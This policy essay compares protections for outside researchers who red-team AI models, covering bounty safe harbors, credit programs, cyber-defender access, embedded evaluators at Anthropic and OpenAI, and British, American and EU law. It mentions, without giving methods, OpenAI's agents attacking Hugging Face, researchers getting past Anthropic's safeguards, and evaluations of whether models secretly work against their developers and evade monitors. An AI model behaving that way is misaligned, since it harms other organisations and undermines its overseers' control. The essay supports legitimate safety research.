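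Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because the government pressured it. The timing fits, but the type of danger may also matter, because defenders can often patch the software that a cyber jailbreak helps someone attack. That would explain stricter secrecy about biological methods, though not about jailbreaks in less dangerous subjects.

### HackerOne's standard clause

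HackerOne published its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026. Its earlier clause, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, covers security research, and companies can adopt either or both. HackerOne stands to gain from the new clause, which it offers to the customers whose bounty programs it hosts. It calls the clause an industry standard in its announcement, but the clause will become one only if companies adopt it.

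HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines good-faith AI research as testing, evaluating, investigating or correcting a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The tester must design the work to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and use the results mainly to promote the security or safety of the system or its users. This definition is broader than the US Justice Department's from 2022, which covers only security flaws. It also leaves out the Justice Department's word "solely", so a researcher who wants to advance her career as well as fix the problem should still qualify.

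Because the definition mentions users, it may exclude some worthwhile research. Reid Southen's tests of Midjourney mainly benefited artists whose work the system imitated, who may not be Midjourney customers. A study of a hiring tool might help rejected applicants who never used it. A sympathetic company could treat such findings as relevant to the system's own safety, but the definition would be clearer if it included everyone the system affects.

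A company that adopts the clause makes three commitments:

- It exempts the research from any part of its terms or usage policy that would interfere with it, on a limited basis.
- It does not sue or "report" the tester, including for bypassing technical measures that protect the system.
- If someone else takes legal action, it makes known that the tester acted in good faith, provided that she asks and it has the information.

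The 2024 model wording also barred companies from threatening legal action, but HackerOne's does not. A company that sent a threatening lawyer's letter but never sued might therefore claim to have kept its promise. HackerOne's wording adds a promise not to report the tester, which makes prosecutors less likely to learn of her work but does not bind them.

The protection applies only to AI systems that the adopting company "owned or controlled". Suppose a bank builds a customer service chatbot on a model it rents from OpenAI. The bank can authorize tests of its chatbot, but it can't authorize an attack on OpenAI's model, and its promise doesn't bind OpenAI. OpenAI might restrict the bank's account if its software flagged the test prompts. A careful tester would ask the bank which company runs the model, and the bank would be wise to ask OpenAI for permission.

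The testing and the report must also both take place while the program is active, so testers could lose protection if a program closes. Anthropic has closed an earlier disclosure program on HackerOne to new submissions, although staff still handle the reports already there. If that program had used the new clause, it would not have covered a tester who found a flaw in the program's last week and reported it a week later.

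Under HackerOne's guidance, a company could not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith, or withdraw protection retroactively, but the short statement that a company adopts contains neither rule. A tester could argue that the guidance explains what the company agreed to, but HackerOne says that each organization is wholly responsible for its own program's rules. Under HackerOne's terms for testers, a company's own policy also takes priority over the platform's general disclosure guidelines. Companies that adopt the clause should put the guidance on good faith into their own policies.

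HackerOne turns on the security clause by default for new programs, but a company has to opt in to the AI clause. After that, the company can't turn the AI clause off without going through HackerOne's staff, which gives testers some protection against its sudden removal.

There is little sign that the leading AI developers have adopted HackerOne's clause. HackerOne (2026) lists Anthropic among its customers but does not name it or any other AI developer as an adopter. Johnson did not name one either, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered his request for comment. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy, the fields for both safe harbors are empty. A company that had adopted the clause would normally want the badge, though an empty field does not prove that Anthropic refused it. OpenAI runs its security bounty on a rival platform, Bugcrowd, so to adopt the clause it would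 have to copy HackerOne's wording into its own rules.

### One study under the present rules

Dana, the imaginary doctoral student studying scam emails in three languages, would get very different treatment depending on whose chatbot she tested.

A researcher testing OpenAI's models would probably have a legal safe harbor if she followed the bounty rules and reported through the form for model issues. She should expect to wait for authorization before publishing, which OpenAI aims, but does not promise, to give within 90 days. If a filter flagged her account on the second day of testing, she would have no right to have an employee check her research plan first and would have to use the ordinary appeal.

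Anthropic's disclosure policy would exclude her study. She could ask for authorization in advance, because the usage policy allows authorized jailbreaking, but Anthropic wouldn't have to agree. If she went ahead without it and emailed her results, her protection would depend on Anthropic's goodwill. The paid program wouldn't help, since it covers biological threats and she is studying fraud. At xAI, she would have an email address to write to.

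A company that adopts HackerOne's clause waives its ban on a researcher's prompts and promises not to sue or report her. It does not promise to keep her account open, explain a suspension or restore access after a mistake. None of the clauses compared here promises an independent appeal. Most of the legal protections that the 2024 proposers asked for now appear in at least one published clause, but the account protections do not.

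Anthropic could give Dana much of the legal protection without writing anything new, because it already runs its public bounty program on HackerOne, where the AI safe harbor is an option in the program settings. It would also need to delete the sentences that make it the sole judge of her good faith, since they would conflict with the safe harbor.

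## Programs that give chosen researchers access

Researchers apply to an access program and the company chooses whom to approve, whereas a safe harbor clause protects anyone who follows its rules, including people the company has never heard of. Approved researchers can get things a safe harbor rarely offers, such as free credits, an unreleased model or a looser filter. But the company can reject applicants without breaking any promise, and it can favor friendly researchers over critics.

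Approval also covers less than applicants might expect. OpenAI and Anthropic could still ban a researcher for her prompts, even if they have read her research plan and are paying for the prompts.

### From application to credits

OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in API credits for research on the responsible use of AI, its risks and its effects on society, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Universities, other research organizations and non-profits that do research are eligible if they are in a country where OpenAI offers its API. OpenAI checks that the proposal fits its priorities and that the applicant and institution are genuine. It particularly wants to help people with little money or institutional support, but someone with no institution doesn't qualify, which seems to rule out an independent artist such as Reid Southen.

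Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes a similar program, which usually gives $1,000 and rarely more. It supports only work on AI safety and alignment (whether a model's goals and behaviour match what people intend), on topics Anthropic considers high priority. Applicants describe their team and topic, and Anthropic lists no requirement that they belong to an institution. Southen could therefore apply, although a study of copied film stills would probably not count as alignment.

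Suppose Dana, the student studying scam emails, applied to both programs on 10 April 2026. Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month, so it would have considered hers on 4 May. OpenAI reviews them in March, June, September and December, and the credits arrive four to six weeks after the review ends, so she might have waited until August. She could have started sooner by paying for the API herself. A full grant would probably cover her study, since it works out to 33 cents for each of her 3,000 prompts.

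OpenAI emails applicants if it rejects them. Anthropic doesn't reply to applicants it turns down, and it reserves the right to reject an application for any reason.

OpenAI doesn't extend its credits, which expire after a year. A researcher who needs more has to apply again and describe her progress. She also has to apply again if she moves to another university, because the credits stay with her original account and affiliation.

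Both companies limit these credits to models that any customer can use. Anthropic reserves its unreleased models for a "very limited number" of partners who test them before launch. It lets some people pay to use certain retired models, which could help researchers repeat old experiments.

### What approval does for the account

OpenAI invites applicants to study how people could misuse its systems and what kinds of red-teaming would help developers. But its *Researcher Access Program application* says that approved researchers must still follow its usage policies. A researcher could get a grant to study scam emails and then lose their account for requesting them. Anyone who loses an account because of safety research can appeal through the help center, as other customers do.

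Anthropic calls jailbreaking research crucial to AI safety, but says that participants in its credit program get no exemption and that its enforcement team will act if an organization's prompts reach its thresholds for violations. Receiving credits therefore doesn't count as the prior authorization that Anthropic's usage policy requires for jailbreaking.

Anthropic sets these thresholds as rates, which favours researchers in busy laboratories. If Dana sent only her 3,000 scam requests, every prompt on her account would break the policy. If she shared an account with colleagues who had sent 300,000 harmless prompts, hers would make up about 1% of the total. Anthropic recommends that large research programs share one account, but if Dana's tests crossed a threshold, her colleagues could lose access too.

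Anthropic offers jailbreakers two alternatives, its bug bounty for model safety and an exemption open only to people who already work closely with an Anthropic employee. The employee starts an internal approval process, and if it succeeds, Anthropic labels the researcher's account. Of everything in these two credit programs, this exemption comes closest to the account protection requested in the 2024 letter.

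In 2024 many researchers suspected that having contacts at OpenAI helped applicants. Anthropic explicitly requires a contact at the company for its exemption. This makes some sense because an employee who works with a researcher knows who she is and what she's doing, but Dana's supervisor knows those things too. The 2024 proposal would have let universities and other outside bodies vouch for researchers, including those without contacts at the company.

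### Can the companies answer everyone?

Anthropic says it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. Reading 2,000 applications at ten minutes each would take one employee about 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work. Many applicants presumably just want free credits. It would be unreasonable to expect a personal explanation for every refusal.

The number of applications doesn't explain the silence, though, since programs could send an automatic email telling people to stop waiting, as OpenAI already does. In the OpenAI forum thread *Researcher Access Program Application*, one user complained of researchers waiting six months for an answer. An anonymous post is weak evidence, but OpenAI's published schedule allows more than four months between applying and receiving credits.

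Neither company's program page lists how many people the company has approved, so outsiders can't tell whether a refusal is unusual or normal. Publishing the number of applications, approvals and suspended grant-holders each year would take little work, and would also show whether approved researchers often lose their accounts.

### OpenAI's Red Teaming Network

OpenAI pays members of its Red Teaming Network for their time and may ask them to test a new model. It chooses members for each project, so some may wait a long time for a suitable one. OpenAI is not currently accepting applications to the network.

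Members of OpenAI's red-teaming program don't need experience with AI, which is sensible because a nurse may spot bad medical advice that a programmer would miss. But OpenAI decides what they test. A member worried about scams in Vietnamese may be invited to test chemistry questions instead, and membership gives her no stated right to run her own study.

Members work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI warns that what they learn on a project may have to stay confidential indefinitely. However, OpenAI has published many of their findings in blog posts and in system cards, the reports it issues about its models. Members can also publish their own separate research.

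### Looser safeguards for defenders

The companies have given more access to people who protect computer systems. In April 2026 OpenAI said it was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It also introduced a version of its model trained to be more permissive about security work. In June the program became part of Daybreak, which now has two tiers, Blue and Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

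Individual applicants must be at least 18 and secure their accounts. OpenAI then considers their identity, the risk, their intended use and whether they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Organizations must provide additional identification and explain their professional use. OpenAI doesn't expect these checks to stop all misuse, but it says they reduce the risk enough for it to offer stronger tools to more defenders.

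Approved users can turn on a setting that reduces refusals, such as the switch in OpenAI's Codex app. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support over six months (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*).

Anthropic was more selective with Project Glasswing. In April 2026 it gave some companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that it thought could make large cyberattacks more likely. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a trade site, reported that by June there were roughly 150 organizations and that they had moved to Mythos 5 with its standard safeguards lifted. Anthropic's own announcements may give a different count.

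Both programs are for using a model on other software. Anthropic describes partners writing patches, detecting threats and simulating attacks on systems to find weak points. OpenAI's list of uses includes "red teaming", which could mislead AI researchers because the term here means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission. OpenAI's June 2026 guidance lists it with penetration testing and exploit development, under authorized offensive testing. The list doesn't include jailbreaking OpenAI's model.

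A member who wants to study the model's own flaws should therefore ask for written permission, since neither company's published list of uses forbids or covers such a study. Researchers at Amazon, which was a Glasswing partner, got past Anthropic's safeguards in June, but they attacked the public model, Fable 5, and no one has shown that Glasswing gave them permission.

A tester given looser safeguards could learn what the model would do without the public filter, which helps to show how much harm a successful jailbreak could cause. This access wouldn't help her measure how often the public filter fails.

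Programs can also change their publication rules. In May 2026, Anthropic began letting Glasswing partners share the vulnerabilities they found with regulators, industry bodies and the public, subject to responsible disclosure, according to Quartz (2026). Partners previously had to keep these findings within the program.

Daybreak weakens one of the usual defences of the credit programs, that companies can't tell a researcher from a misuser by reading prompts. That claim is reasonable, but OpenAI planned to verify thousands of people so that it could give them looser safeguards. Verifying a few hundred red-teamers, who would keep the ordinary filter and ask only not to lose their accounts, should be easier and less risky. Money doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. OpenAI's $1 billion commitment to defenders equals a million grants of $1,000, though part of it pays for training and support.

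OpenAI could reply that verifying someone's identity doesn't reveal what she'll do with an answer. That's a strong reason to track who uses a model with loosened safeguards, but these red-teamers wouldn't be asking for such a model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess finished models and their training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon pledged to do the same.

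Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-level access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

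Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted information. Those terms give METR more freedom than Anthropic and OpenAI first wanted evaluators to have. Reuters had reported that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

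Most evaluators won't get METR's terms. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need its approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and is talking to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four evaluators. The table lists the main arrangements at both companies. A dash marks a detail missing from the accounts cited here.

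| Evaluator and host | People and time | Subject | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | — | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
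| METR at OpenAI | — | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and the systems that monitor models | — |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, from early December | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

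OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and will give its unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

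Access to staff is the most disputed point. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team.

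Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report that and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing gossip, but it also gives OpenAI a chance to discourage a true story before anyone has evidence for it.

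OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This is plausible for a first attempt. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential to the agreement. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing capable evaluators and letting them do valuable work, but he notes that its announcement cited the White House accord and left out Altman's stronger promise.

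### How independent can an invited evaluator be?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and rules out those who hold equity in the company. But Anthropic decides who meets the requirements, as OpenAI does. An evaluator that wants access again the next year has some reason not to offend the company, even if nobody mentions it.

The harshest criticism comes from Gyges (2026), who argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges points out is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding, through a RAND Corporation program, to a charity whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

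These ties are real, and Gyges is right that an accounting firm with similar ones would have trouble calling itself independent. Gyges also rejects the comparison with banks, because bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. But the ties don't prove that METR softens its conclusions, and Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms. In early November METR published a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its models. According to NPR, the report alarmed people in the field and led to calls for new regulation. A captive evaluator would have been unlikely to publish it, though one critical report can't settle whether METR is independent.

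Goodfire's position is more awkward. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment resembles contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. The work could still make the models safer, but it is a weak outside check.

The size of the team may matter as much as money. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because reading the internal reports would use up most of their time. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called Anthropic's announcement the best news he had seen all week. They could both be right, since a small team can find serious problems and still miss most of what happens.

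An earlier investigation shows how easily the material can overwhelm a team. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, which is worth remembering, but the investigators admitted this limitation themselves.)

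### Why uninvited critics still matter

An outsider with only chat access could never check whether a monitoring system failed during training, so embedded evaluators are better placed to answer such questions.

Researchers in these programs study what their agreements cover. OpenAI's first four assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None covers scam emails in Tagalog, racial bias or copied film stills, which affect people using the product now. A company is unlikely to invite someone to investigate a problem it hasn't noticed or would prefer not to discuss. Southen wasn't an approved expert when he showed that Midjourney would copy film stills.

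Uninvited researchers can also check the findings of invited ones. If Transluce's report relies on evidence that OpenAI has redacted, readers will have to trust Transluce about that part. Outsiders testing the released model could still find behaviour that contradicts the report's conclusions, and publish their prompts and results so that others can repeat the tests. They need working accounts to do this, but they don't need to stay on good terms with OpenAI to get another six weeks of access.

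Transluce says embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight, and it supports wider access for other researchers. Like the other agreements, Transluce's is meant for its own staff and doesn't help Dana, who would still be sending her 3,000 prompts under the ordinary usage policy.

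## What legislation protects, and what it leaves out

A developer's promise not to sue can't protect a tester from prosecution or from other people's claims. The developer's written permission helps against a hacking charge, because the CFAA punishes unauthorized access. Other offences depend on what a person makes or keeps, regardless of the developer's consent.

Prosecutors can decline to bring charges, as the Justice Department did for security research in 2022, but lasting protection has to come from legislators. In 2025 and 2026, legislators mostly regulated developers and did not address outside testers. One exception is a British power covering a kind of testing in which the evidence of a flaw may itself be illegal.

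### When the test result is illegal

People use image generators to make sexual images of children, and developers want to know whether their own models would produce them. The direct way to find out is to prompt the models for such images. In Britain it is already a crime to create, possess or distribute these images, including AI-generated ones, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026). American law generally forbids them too, and federal law did not protect companies or researchers who wanted to run the test, as Mithani reported in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025).

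A tester who gets a poison recipe out of a chatbot has broken the developer's terms, but one who gets child sexual abuse material out of an image generator may have committed a crime as soon as the jailbreak works. Keeping the image as proof may be another offence, as may attaching it to a bug report. A prosecutor might well decide not to charge her, but she would be relying on that discretion.

Developers therefore look for indirect evidence. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, suggests checking separately whether the model can produce an image of a child and whether it can produce an image of a nude adult. If it can do both, Thorn considers it capable of combining them, an ability specialists call compositionality.

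The method is better at finding a risk than at ruling one out. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results from a model whose training data had lost about 94% of the material on a particular concept, such as images of children. The model could still draw a child wearing glasses, so cleaning the training data may not remove the ability to depict a concept. Testing the two parts separately also doesn't measure how often a finished product's filters would stop a determined user.

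Developers can study the filters in other ways. *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, a guide from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, includes tests of whether a system describes harmful material or fails to block it, and warns of legal and ethical limits on what testers may generate. A developer could, for instance, send forbidden prompts to a filter with the image model disconnected, so that a failure is logged but no image is generated. An outsider has access only to the finished product, where the same failure produces the image.

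Legal risk limits even specialists' red-teaming. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that his team has to wait for feedback from partners authorized to store and review abuse images, and that Thorn would do more red-teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky. Supporters of the 2024 copyright petition had no evidence this direct, from a named organisation describing work it doesn't do because of the law. Rust-Smith did not, however, identify a particular study.

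### Britain's authorized testers

In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved organisations run these tests. Ministers could designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and works to remove abuse images online, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. Reports of AI-generated abuse material to the foundation rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025.

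Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has allowed ministers to make regulations that give a defence to people whom the Secretary of State has authorized to test technology. The testing must investigate whether someone made or adapted the technology to create prohibited material, or whether people could use it to do so. An earlier version of the clause covered only investigations of child sexual abuse image-generators, as the UK government explained when it replaced the clause. The final version can also cover tests of ordinary commercial models.

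The Act lists the offences to which the defence can apply. They include making indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating intimate images of adults who have not consented. The list contains no hacking or terrorism offences, though ministers can change it.

The Act protects testers only once regulations are in place and the tester or their organisation has an authorization. Someone who began generating test images on 29 June, relying only on the new power, would have had no more legal protection than before. Ministers may attach conditions to an authorization, charge fees to recover their costs, and suspend or withdraw it. Breaking a condition can become an offence punishable with a fine. The government also planned a group of AI and child safety experts to protect the data, prevent leaks and support testers distressed by the work, according to PublicTechnology's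 *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025).

The same Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator built or adapted for child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence had not come into force by August 2026. It has defences for the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom and people investigating crime, but no general defence for researchers. The UK government expects to use the testing power to let suitable organisations hold such generators and learn what they can do.

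The government grants this legal protection, so a developer that dislikes a tester's findings can't cancel it. That is an improvement on policies that let the company judge whether a tester acted in good faith. However, the Act doesn't require developers to cooperate, so an authorized charity could still lose its account for sending forbidden prompts.

The defence also does not apply outside Britain. If the charity tested a model hosted in the United States and it produced an illegal image, a copy might be stored on the developer's American servers, and a British authorization would not bind American prosecutors. The developer would probably have to report the image to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. Testing a downloaded copy of the model in Britain would avoid many of these problems, but the results might not apply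 to the hosted product.

### The American proposals

Some American states protect this testing in their own laws. Arkansas, for example, exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing abuse images, but a state can't exempt anyone from the stricter federal laws. The same limit would apply to the state safe harbor that OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* proposes for good-faith efforts to prevent child sexual abuse material.

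Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow federal safe harbor. She told Mithani that the Justice Department could also publish a letter reassuring testers, as it did for security research, or the president could issue an executive order, but that a later administration could withdraw either. Private agreements between the department and individual companies would not work for the whole industry. Newser reported that she again called for hearings and a safe harbor after a scandal over images made with xAI's Grok.

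Pfefferkorn would limit immunity to people who work for a company or have a contract with it, to keep child abusers from posing as safety staff to claim the protection. This would exclude every independent red-teamer. Elsewhere that would defeat the purpose of a safe harbor, but it is easier to defend here because the image itself is the harm, and reporting a flaw responsibly cannot undo it. The public would have to trust the company's account of its results, however, unless Congress also let an outside body test without the company's invitation, as Britain plans to do.

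A Senate bill from John Cornyn and Andy Kim addresses an earlier stage than red-teaming. It would encourage companies to screen training data for abuse images and would legally protect those that follow the guidelines in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*. Redmiles's results suggest that finished models would still need red-teaming even if their training data were clean.

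### Ten measures in seven states

American states have been more active on frontier AI, the most capable models. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (August 2026) reviews ten measures, four of them law, in seven states. Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of security researchers, found that none of the ten regulates researchers or makes them liable, but none includes a safe harbor for authorized security research that uses a frontier model.

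The review covers people who use a model to test other systems, such as a consultant who asks Claude to help probe a hospital's network with the hospital's permission. People who attack Claude's own safeguards are in a different position, which the review doesn't assess separately. The table shows eight of the measures.

| Measure | Status in August 2026 | Cyberattacks that count as a catastrophic risk | Harm needed |
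|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | By a model acting without meaningful human oversight | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | As in California | As in California |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | As in California | As in California |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Law | As in California, but only if the access is unauthorized | As in California |
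| Massachusetts S 3228 | Senate version, in conference with the House | As in California | As in California |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Not law | Any that a model conducts or assists | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Illinois HB 3506 | In committee since April 2025 | As in Michigan | As in Michigan |
| New Jersey A 5275 / S 4446 | Not law | None named | 25 deaths |

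Michigan's wording is the broadest because it covers any attack in which a model helps, whether or not the system's owner agreed to it. California's wording excludes a consultant who directs each step. It could include an AI agent that scans a client's network overnight unsupervised, but only if the damage were enormous.

Disclose.io describes the measures as requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report incidents. That fits California's law, which requires developers to publicize their safety efforts, according to IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*. California also lets concerned individuals report safety incidents to the state, so an outsider who finds a serious enough problem can bypass the company. But reporting to the state doesn't prevent the company from closing her account.

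The frontier section of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) bars developers from punishing employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel by 1 January 2027. It doesn't require a safety framework, a difference from California's law that the law firm Kilpatrick notes in *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation*. The protection covers only employees who are responsible for certain serious risks, so it doesn't cover outside testers. A developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

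None of the states protected outside testers, possibly because their laws followed industry practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the most demanding proposals failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. Most developers did not offer safe harbors for jailbreaking, so a law that copied their practice would not have contained one. Another possible reason is that legislators did not think about it.

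### Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack

Disclose.io singles out Connecticut for praise because of how its law defines a cyberattack. Under that definition, someone or something must access a computer, system, network or the information on it without authorization or beyond the authorization granted, and the access must impair the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

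Suppose a hospital hires a consultant to attack its network, and her AI agent knocks a server offline. If the contract allowed that, it would not be a cyberattack under this definition. If the agent got into a supplier's network and deleted files there, that would meet both parts of the definition. If it only read the supplier's files, the access would be unauthorized but would impair nothing, so it would still fall outside the definition.

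A definition like this is weaker than a safe harbor because it covers only what the law counts as a risk and leaves the developer free to act on its own view. The developer could still filter out the consultant's prompts or ban her without breaking the law. A safe harbor would forbid the developer from treating her authorized test as misuse. Disclose.io makes this distinction and concludes that no state has enacted such a safe harbor.

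Disclose.io argues that Connecticut's definition keeps authorized tests out of the risks a developer must plan for, but Connecticut does not require developers to plan for any risks. In practice, the definition affects which concerns an employee can raise with legal protection. Its wording would be much more useful in a law like California's, which requires developers to publish how they manage such risks.

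None of this applies to a person who jailbreaks a chatbot. Connecticut's definition of catastrophic risk concerns what the model does, and getting a chatbot to write a scam email doesn't involve accessing anyone's network or damaging data.

### Do these laws make filters stricter?

Disclose.io worries that a documented duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks indirectly gives developers one more reason to refuse requests that look like hacking, though it labels this an inference. Most of the measures give developers no reason to check first whether the user has permission. The harm thresholds don't remove the problem, because developers assess a model's capabilities, and a capability that could in theory cause a billion dollars of damage is also useful in ordinary security work.

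These laws give developers an incentive to refuse requests, since a company that wrongly refuses a consultant loses a little goodwill, while one that helps a serious attacker may have to explain its safety framework to a state attorney general. But developers refused such requests before any of these laws existed, as Disclose.io acknowledges. Their own fears, concern for their reputations and pressure from Washington also encourage them to refuse.

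After California's law took effect in January 2026, two companies subject to it loosened restrictions on their models. OpenAI gave thousands of verified defenders a more permissive model in the following months, and Anthropic loosened the biology filter on Claude Fable 5 in August. Events that year do not show a general tightening that the state laws could explain. The clearest case of a government making a filter stricter is the new cyber filter on Fable 5, which followed a federal order that had taken the model offline. Such an order puts far more pressure on a company than a duty to publish a framework.

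The laws may instead encourage companies to give some users more access than others. *Policy Pulse* (2026), Disclose.io's newsletter, reports that in September 2026 Google released a cybersecurity model only to "trusted defenders" through a new Fairwind Program, and OpenAI restricted Astra's advanced cyber abilities to people it had vetted. The newsletter describes this as private vetting in place of a licence or law. A large security firm can pass such vetting more easily than an independent researcher, so the researcher may face the strict public filter while the firm does not.

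The inferred effect is plausible but has not been measured. Researchers could test for it by sending the same harmless but suspicious-looking security prompts to several models before and after a law takes effect. New York sets its threshold for large developers at $500 million in annual revenue, so models from smaller companies could serve as a rough comparison, although they also differ in capability from those of large companies.

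### What the EU asks developers to promise evaluators

The European Union's AI Act requires more testing than the American state laws do. Developers must evaluate any general-purpose model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, for which developers may use their own staff or outsiders. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. These provisions don't give uninvited researchers a right to test a model or to keep their accounts.

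The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, goes much further. Signing it is voluntary and gives a developer a way to show that it complies with the Act. Besides testing their own models, signatories agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for suitable evaluators and found none. After release, they must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish their criteria for choosing among applicants.

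The final code does protect these evaluators from retaliation. Signatories promise not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for their testing or for publishing what they find. "Technically" presumably covers closing or restricting an account, which none of the companies' own safe harbor clauses promises to avoid. The evaluator has to meet several conditions in return:

- She must not intentionally disrupt the service, unless the company has allowed it.
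- She must not intentionally access or use confidential user data unlawfully. If she comes across such data, she may collect only what she needs, must not spread it, and must delete it as soon as the law allows.
- She must not use her access for activities that seriously endanger public safety.
- She must not use her findings to threaten the company, its users or others. Disclosure on an agreed timetable doesn't count as a threat.
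- She must follow the company's published disclosure procedure.

That procedure can't let the company delay publication more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, outside exceptional cases such as when publication would materially increase the risk. Thirty business days is six weeks, about half the customary 90 days. Anthropic's disclosure policy sets no limit.

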